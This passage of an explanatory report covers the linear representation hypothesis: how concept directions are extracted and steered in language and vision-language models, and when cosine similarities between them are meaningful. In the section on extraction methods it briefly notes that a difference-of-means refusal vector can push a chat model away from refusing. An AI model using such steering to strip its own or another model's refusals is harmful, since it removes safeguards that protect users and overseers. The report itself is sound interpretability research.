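# The linear representation hypothesis and non-orthogonal concept directions in multimodal models

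## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction inside a model?

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. A concept here is any piece of information that recurs across inputs, such as "a dog", "the colour red" or "words of praise". If the hypothesis holds for a concept, we can read that concept from a weighted sum of the activations and change it by adding a suitable vector to them. Much work on interpreting and controlling AI models relies on this. Researchers first studied the hypothesis in language models and now apply it to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

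People often add a second claim to the first, that unrelated concepts have directions at right angles to each other, so changing one concept does not change the other. A third claim is that adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs will in practice change its behaviour as intended. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true, though they are easy to confuse.

### Activations, dot products and angles

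Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. A piece is either a token (a word or part of a word) or a small patch of an image. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, *d* is 4,096.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture whose layers all communicate through one running vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

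new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A vector that a researcher adds partway through also joins this sum and is available to all later layers.

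Looking for a concept in a single neuron, one number in the list, often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream, there is also no operation that singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction.

The rest of this report relies mainly on two vector operations, the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. For an activation *h* = (3, 4) and a direction *u* = (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Because *u* has length 1, this is how far *h* extends along *u*. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Since *h* has length 5, its cosine similarity with *u* is 3/5 = 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal), and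 −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vector *w* = (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.6 with *u*, so the two are anti-aligned, and moving one unit along *w* also moves 0.6 units backwards along *u*.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

Vision-language models (VLMs) take in both images and text, and they have two common designs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses separate networks for images and text. Each network maps its input to a single vector in a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity of matching image-caption pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs. A user can classify a photograph by checking whether its vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat".

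Alibaba's Qwen3-VL follows the other design. A vision encoder computes vectors for the patches of an image, and a small connecting network converts them to the width the language model uses. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the text tokens, and the same layers process both. The model outputs text.

What counts as a "concept direction" depends on the model's design. Work on CLIP mostly studies the single final vector for each image or caption. In Qwen3-VL, a researcher has to choose a layer and a set of token positions, in either the vision encoder or the language model, and may find different directions in different places. Qwen3-VL also generates text, so adding a vector to its activations can visibly change what it writes about a picture.

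### From word analogies to a general hypothesis

The idea became prominent through word vectors. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined the vectors that an early neural language model had learned for individual words from 320 million words of broadcast news. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, apple minus apples was close to car minus cars. To solve the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?", one can therefore compute king − man + woman, which is very close to queen, and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the best set of vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time.

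The regularity was real but far from exact, and later results depended heavily on the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the observation into a general claim about neural networks and popularised its present name. In their formulation each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present:

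*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Here *W*₁ is the direction of the first feature and *x*₁ is its value. Only this last step is linear. The network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out whether a picture contains a dog, and the hypothesis is about how it stores the result. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect linear storage. Networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step. Their paper is also the main source for the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

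Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, but different authors meant different things by it.

### Three forms of the claim

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) grouped these meanings into three and tested each on LLaMA-2.

The subspace form predicts that queen minus king is parallel to woman minus man, and to the difference between any other two words that differ only in gender. For images, the corresponding prediction is that the activation for a red square minus that for a blue square is parallel to the activation for a red circle minus that for a blue circle. Park and colleagues collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including gender, verb forms and translations between languages. For each pair, they averaged the differences of the concept's other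 pairs to get a direction, then measured how closely the pair's own difference aligned with it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

In the measurement form, a concept is linear if a linear probe can read it from the activation. The probe takes the dot product of the activation with one fixed vector, the readout direction, and may add a constant. The experiment on LLaMA-2 used passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French-to-Spanish direction, which came from word pairs alone, gave mostly negative dot products for the French passages and positive ones for the Spanish. The male-to-female direction did not help distinguish the two languages.

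A probe can succeed even where the subspace form fails. Suppose that changing a square from blue to red shifts the activation in one direction, and changing a circle from blue to red shifts it in a very different direction. A flat boundary may still separate all the red shapes from all the blue ones. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of how vision models represent concepts, distinguishes the two properties because linear separability is widespread in modern models but does not guarantee a consistent direction along which one could edit the concept.

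Under the intervention form, adding the right vector to an activation should change one concept and leave the others as they were. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the opening "Long live the", where its most likely next word is "king". They then added increasing multiples of a male-to-female vector to the activation from which the model computes the next word. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" was the most likely word, and at 0.4 the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". In a related test, the same kind of change raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without affecting capitalisation, as measured by the odds of "King" against "king".

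Park and colleagues also prove that the three forms are linked, given suitable assumptions and a special rule for measuring angles, the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model turns its activation into a choice of word. In experiments, probes tend to be clearest and interventions most effective in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch. Evidence for one form in the middle layers of a VLM therefore at best suggests the other two.

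### Do all concepts have directions, or only some?

The hypothesis also has a weak and a strong form, which Smith (2024) distinguishes in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong form all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about whether the undiscovered ones are linear.

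Several solid counterexamples count against the strong form of the hypothesis. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is best treated as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form, by contrast, is very hard to falsify because it claims only that some features are linear, so a defender can dismiss any nonlinear feature as an exception. Positive results do not support a general conclusion either. Evidence about one feature does not apply to another, even when both have the same name. For example, one study of "gender" looked at word pairs like king and queen, while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result for one model also need not hold for its successor.

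They propose making a narrower claim. To be testable, it must specify the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. An experiment with the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small transformer on game records, then used linear probes to recover the state of the board from its activations. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The first result alone would have suggested that the representation was nonlinear.

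Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether they mean that a linear readout exists or that the model uses the information to produce its output. A probe can establish only that the readout exists. I find this demand the more important of their two for steering research, because a direction is no help in steering if no later layer uses it.

### How researchers extract a direction

In practice a concept direction is whatever vector a particular method produces, and four methods are common.

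The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Barez and colleagues describe such a vector for refusal, the average activation on prompts that a chat model refuses minus the average on comparable prompts that it answers. This vector can push the model towards refusing or away from it.

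Class centroids extend this to concepts with more than two values, such as colour. The centroid of "red" is the average activation over all red examples. The centroids of different colours share a large common part, so researchers usually subtract the overall average from each one (centring). With two classes of equal size, each centred centroid is half the difference of means, up to sign.

The third option is to use the weights of a probe, which an optimiser adjusts to find the readout direction that best predicts the label on a set of examples. The resulting vector can include more than the concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, the French texts in a collection are disproportionately about men, so a probe for French could also pick up gender. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about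 the activations.

All three methods need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few entries at a time. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list *z* that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder multiplies *z* by the dictionary *D* to get an approximation of *h*. Training minimises

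‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of *D* is a candidate concept direction, which researchers interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Depending on the training settings, an SAE may learn the same feature twice, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one.

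Whichever method supplies the vector *v*, additive steering uses it in the same way. While the model runs, one replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where the number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The model's weights stay as they were. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the direction has a causal influence, although, as Barez and colleagues caution, the added vector may affect several features at once.

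The four methods do not all estimate the same kind of object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by changing coordinates. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, a difference of means also doubles in that coordinate, but a probe's weight there must halve to keep the probe's output the same. The difference of means is a displacement within the activation space, while the probe's weights are a rule for measuring activations, though both are stored as lists of *d* numbers. An SAE contains both kinds of object, with readout directions in its encoder and displacements in its decoder.

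### What the three forms leave open

This difference determines how much the LRH implies about angles between concepts. The subspace form compares examples of a single concept, and the measurement form requires only that a readout direction exist, so neither constrains those angles. The intervention form comes closer to requiring orthogonality, since changing one concept must leave the others unchanged. But *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that each concept's direction has to be orthogonal to the readout directions of the other concepts, while the concept directions themselves may overlap.

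None of the three forms implies that different concepts have orthogonal directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the direction of "red" be (1, 0) and that of "round" be (−0.6, 0.8), and let every activation be a sum of the two in varying amounts. Making an object redder by one unit always adds (1, 0), as the subspace form requires. The readout direction (1, 0.75) recovers the amount of red exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the red direction and 0 with the round one. The readout direction (0, 1.25) does the same for round. Adding (1, 0) therefore raises the reading for red by one and leaves the reading for round unchanged. All three forms hold exactly, even though the two concept directions have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

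## Why are the directions of different concepts expected to be orthogonal?

The LRH does not imply that different concepts have orthogonal directions, but researchers have given four reasons to expect it. These reasons are based on a theory of how to measure angles in a language model, the need to store many features in few dimensions, the way gradient descent trains a model, and the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar things.

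### Training does not fix the angles

Park and colleagues expect orthogonal directions only for concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of their values. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot become French and Russian at once.

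The obvious test is to compute the cosine similarity of two separable concepts and see whether it is 0. In the last layer of a language model, however, that number depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. At this point the model has a context vector λ for the text so far and an output vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the word's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

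P(word *y* after text *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*))

Now take any invertible matrix *A*. Replace every output vector γ with *A*γ and every context vector λ with *A*⁻ᵀλ, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of *A*. The two changes cancel:

(*A*⁻ᵀλ) · (*A*γ) = λᵀ*A*⁻¹*A*γ = λ · γ

Every word has the same probability in both versions of the model. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so both versions get the same score. However, the angles between output vectors generally differ between them.

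For example, suppose two concepts have the output directions (1, 0) and (−0.33, 0.944). Both have length 1, and their cosine is −0.33. Let *A* turn each output vector (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + 0.35*y*, 1.06*y*). This leaves the first direction unchanged and moves the second to (0, 1), so the cosine is now 0. To preserve the dot products, each context vector (*p*, *q*) becomes (*p*, −0.33*p* + 0.944*q*). For instance, the context vector (2, 1) has dot products of 2 and 0.28 with the original directions. It becomes (2, 0.28), which has the same dot products with the new directions. The transformed model therefore produces the same text as the original, even though the concepts have changed from anti-aligned to orthogonal.

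### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Every inner product on the space has the form *u*ᵀ*Mv* for some matrix *M*, and the ordinary dot product is the case where *M* is the identity matrix. Park and colleagues propose choosing *M* so that causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and they call the result a causal inner product. Because orthogonality is part of this definition, the claim left to test is that a single *M* works for all separable pairs at once.

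Finding *M* directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a simple estimate, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors:

*M* = Cov(γ)⁻¹

The covariance matrix records how widely the output vectors spread in each direction. Using its inverse amounts to stretching and squeezing the space until the vectors spread equally in all directions, which is called whitening. The assumption leaves a family of inner products, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing among them and use the simplest.

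The benefit is a theorem about steering. Let γ_W be the output direction of a concept W, such as gender, and let λ_W = *M*γ_W be its steering vector. Adding *c*λ_W to the context vector changes the log odds of another concept Z, such as language, in proportion to

*c*λ_W · γ_Z = *c*γ_Wᵀ*M*γ_Z

The right-hand side is *c* times the causal inner product of the two concepts, which is 0 if they are separable. Steering gender therefore doesn't change the language, while the log odds of the target gender rise steadily with *c*. The steering vector for W is orthogonal to the readout direction for Z under the ordinary dot product, but the readout directions γ_W and γ_Z may have a cosine of −0.33.

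Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for every pair of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most values were close to 0. The larger ones mostly fell within groups of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four translation concepts. Capitalisation also overlapped with every translation concept except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own.

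To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well on LLaMA-2, though it showed a large overlap between word frequency and many concepts that should be separable from it, and it missed the relation between English-to-French and French-to-German. On Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, the ordinary dot product showed no meaningful pattern, while the causal inner product still did. An ordinary cosine can thus be informative in one model and misleading in another. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds some support for whitening. It reports that SAEs trained on unwhitened output vectors produced features with no coherent meaning.

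The steering tests also agreed with the theorem. Besides the change from "king" to "queen" described earlier, Park and colleagues found that steering with a French-to-Spanish vector affected neither gender nor capitalisation. But steering did not always make the intended word the most likely one. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest steering towards female ranked "woman" first, ahead of "queen".

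These tests provide less evidence beyond the inner products than they seem to. In the last layer, the log odds of "King" against "king" equal λ · (γ(King) − γ(king)), so adding a steering vector changes them by a causal inner product. If that inner product is near 0, the log odds barely change and the steering test has to succeed.

This simple relation between activations and outputs holds only in the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the other layers to future research.

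### Do random concepts pass the same test?

Near-zero values are good evidence for the theory only if unrelated vectors would not also produce them. Lee and colleagues note that Golechha and Nandi (2024) weakened this evidence by pointing out that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives the full argument for expecting near-orthogonality in high dimensions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. Whitening makes near-orthogonality even more likely because it spreads the output vectors as evenly as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted right angles would appear even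 for arbitrary categories. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions (LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens), so the effect is only approximate.

For the essay's experiments, the critics used code from a follow-up paper in which Park and co-authors extended their theory to hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. The critics replaced the animals with nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". They found the same right angles, and found them again after replacing the model's output vectors with random ones. The directions for joy and sadness were also orthogonal, although opposites would be expected to have a negative cosine. The critics consider this a serious defect for steering, because a single direction could not then be used to move from sadness to joy.

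Park and co-authors replied with additional baselines. Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and they showed that this fails when a random concept takes the place of "animal". Lee and colleagues find this comparison largely trivial. If *m* is the vector for "mammal" and *r* is a random vector, then *m* · *r* is close to 0, so

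(*m* − *r*) · *r* ≈ −‖*r*‖²

This cannot be 0, whatever the model has learned. Another baseline is more convincing. When Park and co-authors used separate sets of words to estimate the broader and narrower concepts, the right angles disappeared for shuffled word vectors but remained for the real ones. This suggests that meaning contributes to the geometry of hierarchies, but it does not establish whether the same is true for separable concepts like language and gender.

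Shared words could also produce the groups of related concepts in LLaMA-2. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" then have a cosine of 0.5 because "accept" appears in both, while two differences with no word in common have a cosine of 0. Concepts whose word lists overlap will therefore look related even if the model has learned nothing about how they relate.

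When steering a model, a right angle between two concept directions prevents interference whether it comes from the concepts' meanings or from chance. The objection matters more for the theory, because the measurements on LLaMA-2 then do not show that the model represents separable concepts in a special way.

### Many features in few dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually orthogonal directions, so superposition requires some overlap. A small tolerance makes an enormous difference, however. Garg and colleagues use a standard result that two random directions, built from entries of equal size and random sign, have a cosine outside ±μ with a probability of at most

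2 exp(−*d*μ²/2)

For *d* = 4,096, this guarantees a set of about 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines all lie within ±0.1. If we allow cosines up to ±0.2, the number rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷. A model can therefore represent many features with little interference by using nearly orthogonal directions, and it is unlikely to run out of them.

Directions can overlap more than this in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and left out the other three. When the features were rare, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The cosine between directions to neighbouring corners is 0.31, and between the other pairs it is −0.81, compared with 0 for orthogonal directions.

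Rare features interfere less because they seldom occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, but it can make the other appear present too. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and each can distort the measured strength of the other. If independent features each occur with probability *p*, the chance of alternating interference is proportional to *p* and the chance of simultaneous interference to *p*², so simultaneous interference quickly becomes negligible as features get rarer. In toy models, features that often occur together tend not to overlap, while features that seldom do are more likely to. Mutually exclusive features are especially well suited to sharing dimensions because they never cause simultaneous interference.

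Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a network needs to store *m* features so that a linear readout can recover each feature's value with an error below ε. They assume that at most *k* features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough. The proof uses nearly orthogonal directions, each of which also serves as the readout for its feature. If the cosine between any two directions is below ε/*k* in absolute value, the other active features together add an error of less than ε. No arrangement can do much better for a linear readout, which needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. Nonlinear decoding needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions.

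This does not mean that the feature directions have to be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues also construct an arrangement in which they almost coincide. Start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, plus two more, *a*\* and *b*\*, that are nearly orthogonal to all of these and to each other. Then give feature *i* the direction *aᵢ* and the readout *bᵢ*:

*aᵢ* = *cᵢ* + 3*a*\*

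*bᵢ* = *cᵢ* + 3*b*\*

All the feature directions contain the same large component 3*a*\*, so any two of them have a cosine of about 0.9. The readouts are nearly orthogonal to *a*\*, so this component barely affects them. The dot product of *bᵢ* is close to 1 with *aᵢ* and close to 0 with any other feature's direction. With enough dimensions, the readouts are as accurate as before, even though each feature's direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own readout.

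The vectors in this arrangement are about 3.2 units long, and a limit on length would rule it out. Garg and colleagues prove that if no direction or readout is longer than 1 and the readouts are exact, all feature directions must be orthogonal. The limit has to be very strict, though. If vectors may have length γ, their bound for exact readouts allows cosines of up to

√(1 − 1/γ⁴)

A maximum length of 1.1 allows two features to have a cosine of 0.56, and a maximum of 1.03 is enough for a cosine of −0.33. Superposition thus makes near-orthogonality convenient, but moderate overlap does very little harm if later layers use suitable readouts.

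### What gradient descent favours

The ordinary dot product worked fairly well on LLaMA-2 even though the training objective does not fix the angles. This may be because the training procedure favours some of the equally good solutions over others, as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) suggests.

In a simplified model of language, each text reflects a list of hidden yes-or-no concepts. The context determines some of these concepts, and the next word reveals all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes royalty but leaves gender open until "king" or "queen" follows.

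The argument has two steps. In the first, gradient descent aligns a concept's direction among the context vectors with its direction among the output vectors. Once the context has established a concept's value, words with a different value should have a probability of 0. A softmax never reaches 0, so training keeps increasing the relevant dot products. In the simplest case, training minimises exp(−*u* · *v*), where *u* is a context vector and *v* is an output vector. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of *v* to *u* and a multiple of *u* to *v*, so both vectors grow without limit and their cosine similarity approaches 1.

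The second step uses independence: if two concepts are unrelated, learning one from the context should not change the odds of the other. Since these odds depend on a dot product, the output direction of gender, for example, must be orthogonal to the change in the context vector that comes from learning the language. By the first step, that change points in the output direction of language. The output directions of gender and language are therefore orthogonal, this time under the ordinary dot product.

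In simulations with three to seven concepts and the same number of dimensions, a concept's context and output directions had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Different concepts had nearly orthogonal directions even when they were statistically related. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training makes the vectors long, while fitting the data often requires only small dot products between different concepts, so the cosines are close to 0.

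The alignment is much weaker in a real model. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in only one or two words and compared the differences in LLaMA-2's context and output vectors. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching differences and 0.011 for mismatched ones. The effect has the predicted sign, but the proof of orthogonality requires a cosine of 1. Alignment also fell in the simulations when some combinations of concepts never occurred, to 0.70 with twelve concepts. This is probably the more realistic case, because real text omits many combinations. The proof of alignment covers only a small part of the training problem and assumes that the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long within each of the two groups.

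Orthogonality can also come from the statistics of the training text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies word2vec, a method that learns word vectors from how often words appear near each other. In the paper's idealised version, the dot product of two word vectors depends only on how far apart the words are in a tree of categories, because closely related words appear together more often. Suppose the tree divides organisms into animals (*bird* and *fish*) and plants (*flower* and *tree*). The direction from plants to animals is *bird* + *fish* − *flower* − *tree*, and the direction from fish to bird is *bird* − *fish*. *Bird* and *fish* are equally far from *flower* and equally far from *tree*, so all the terms in the dot product of these two directions cancel and the directions are orthogonal.

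Nava and Wyart's theory predicts a broader pattern, which they found in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma-2B. They conclude that approximate orthogonality in a hierarchy can result from symmetries in how words occur together, and does not require the model to have exactly orthogonal concept directions.

### Recognising new combinations

The theories of Park and Jiang concern language models. For vision models, the main argument starts from compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. A model that has seen many pictures of cats on people should still recognise the person in a picture of a person on a cat. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what structure a model's activations must have for it to generalise in this way.

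They describe each image by its values for *k* concepts, such as colour and shape, and train linear readouts on only some of the possible combinations. They then set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** the readouts must be able to represent every combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations must classify all the others correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets must give every image the same probabilities.

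The theorem covers concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss. The permitted training sets contain either just over half of all combinations or one starting combination plus the *k* combinations that differ from it in a single concept. For six concepts, these sets contain 33 or 7 of the 64 combinations. If all three requirements hold, each activation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference between the vectors for a concept's two values must be orthogonal to the corresponding difference for any other concept. Conversely, activations with this structure meet the requirements.

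A small example shows why stability matters. Let the change from blue to red be *c* = (1, 0) and the change from square to circle be *s* = (−0.33, 0.944). With the blue square at the origin, the red square is at *c*, the blue circle at *s* and the red circle at *c* + *s*. Gradient descent finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two colours. If we leave the red circle out of training, the readout direction for red is *c*, which gives a reading of 1 for the red square and 0.67 for the red circle. If we leave out the blue circle instead, the readout direction is *c* + 0.33*s*, which is orthogonal to *s*, so both red shapes get the same reading.

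Both readouts classify all four images correctly, and in this example they would do so for any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5. Only the stability requirement fails, because the readouts differ in how strongly they indicate red. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. Their ideal therefore requires exact orthogonality, but a model can recognise new combinations without it.

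They also measured how close real models come to this structure, using several versions of CLIP, the similar image-text model SigLIP, and DINO, a family of vision models trained without captions. The image collections systematically varied properties such as shape, size, position and colour. Sums of one vector per concept value explained about 40 to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the activations, more than for a random baseline. Models in which these sums explained more of the variation also recognised more of the unseen combinations.

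The average similarity was 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts. In an untrained network, the similarity between different concepts was 0.32, so training seems to bring them closer to orthogonality. Accuracy correlated with how well the sums fit, so the correlation does not show that more orthogonal concepts improve recognition.

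Uselis and colleagues also prove that a model needs at least *k* dimensions to recognise every combination of *k* concepts with linear readouts. This is compatible with superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, because superposition relies on only a few features being active at once. The bound applies when the readouts must work for every combination.

### Which concepts should be orthogonal?

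These arguments do not predict right angles between all concepts. A surface cannot be both red and blue all over, so the two colours are not causally separable. Uselis and colleagues place no condition on the angle between two values of the same concept, and in superposition, overlap between mutually exclusive features causes little interference. A negative cosine between red and blue is therefore unsurprising. Red and round are a better test of orthogonality, because an object can have either property without the other.

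Whether two concepts count as independent depends on the definition. Causal separability requires only that every combination of the concepts is possible, while the proof by Jiang and colleagues requires that one concept provides no statistical information about the other. Yellow and banana-shaped meet the first condition, because a banana could be blue, but they fail the second in ordinary photographs. A measured overlap between their directions could reflect how often they occur together in the training data.

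Even for concepts that are independent in both senses, orthogonality is an additional assumption or an ideal. A cosine of −0.33 between the directions of two such concepts would conflict with it, but not with the linear representation hypothesis.

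## What does the cosine similarity of two concept directions show?

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.33 for two sets of visual features in Qwen3-VL. Whether that is large depends on the cosine we would expect for two unrelated concepts. This expected value is often not 0, and it varies with the extraction method and where in the model the directions come from.

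### How large a cosine can arise by chance?

When two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1 point in random directions in *d* dimensions, we can rotate them together until *u* = (1, 0, …, 0) without changing the angle between them. Their cosine is then *v*₁, the first entry of *v*. The squares of the *d* entries of *v* sum to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of *v*₁² is 1/*d*. Since *v*₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For *d* = 4,096, this is 0.016, the typical deviation given earlier. In high dimensions the angles approximately follow a bell curve, according to *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013), so about 95% of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within ±0.03. A value of −0.33 is 21 standard deviations from 0.

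Researchers often use this baseline. For instance, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that any cosine beyond ±0.05 is more than three standard deviations from chance. But the baseline assumes that every direction in the space is equally likely, while real concept directions come from activations, which vary far more along some directions than others. If the possible directions are spread evenly over only *r* of the *d* dimensions, the same derivation gives a standard deviation of 1/√*r*. A cosine of −0.33 is then about one standard deviation from 0 if *r* = 9, and more than three only if *r* is at least 83.

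Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured the difference in Qwen3-14B, a text-only language model. They took pairs of contrasting examples and extracted a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They then computed its cosine with 320 comparison directions of each of three kinds:

| Comparison directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
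|---|---|---|
| Random, in the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight dimensions of greatest variation | 0.34 | 8% |
| From the same pairs, with the two labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 25% |

If a vector lies entirely within an eight-dimensional subspace, its cosines with random directions in that subspace have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35. The measured standard deviation is 0.34, which implies that nearly all of the steering vector lies in the subspace. A cosine of −0.33 would be ordinary in either of the last two rows.

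The surprising result in the last row occurs because swapping labels at random mainly shortens the average difference, and cosine similarity ignores length. If the pairs differ along a common axis, the shuffled average still tends to lie near that axis, pointing one way or the other. Luo and colleagues show that the spread in cosine similarity depends on how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the steering vector. The number of pairs cancels out of their formula, so collecting more pairs does not reduce this spread.

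Random directions are too weak a baseline for comparing two concepts, and label-swapped directions still contain much of the concept they are supposed to lack. An intermediate baseline uses artificial activations that have the same covariance as the real ones but contain no concepts. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) pairs this with a second baseline that shuffles each coordinate separately across the data, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes the correlations between coordinates. A result that exceeds both baselines reflects structure that neither preserves.

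Such baselines can explain much of an apparent effect. Clusters of word representations seemed hundreds of times better separated than randomly shuffled groups. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) compared them with clusters in artificial data of matching covariance, and the advantage fell to a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. This test is deliberately strict, because real categories help create the covariance that the artificial data copies.

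### Subtracting a mean pushes cosines down

Centring class centroids can produce negative cosines by itself. Suppose there are *K* classes with centred centroids *c*₁, …, *c*_K. These vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. Multiplying it out gives

0 = ‖*c*₁ + … + *c*_K‖² = (sum of all ‖*cᵢ*‖²) + (sum of all *cᵢ* · *cⱼ* with *i* ≠ *j*)

If every centred vector has length *ℓ*, the first sum is *Kℓ*². The second has *K*(*K* − 1) terms, whose average is *ℓ*² times the average cosine. Solving for that average gives

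average cosine = −1/(*K* − 1)

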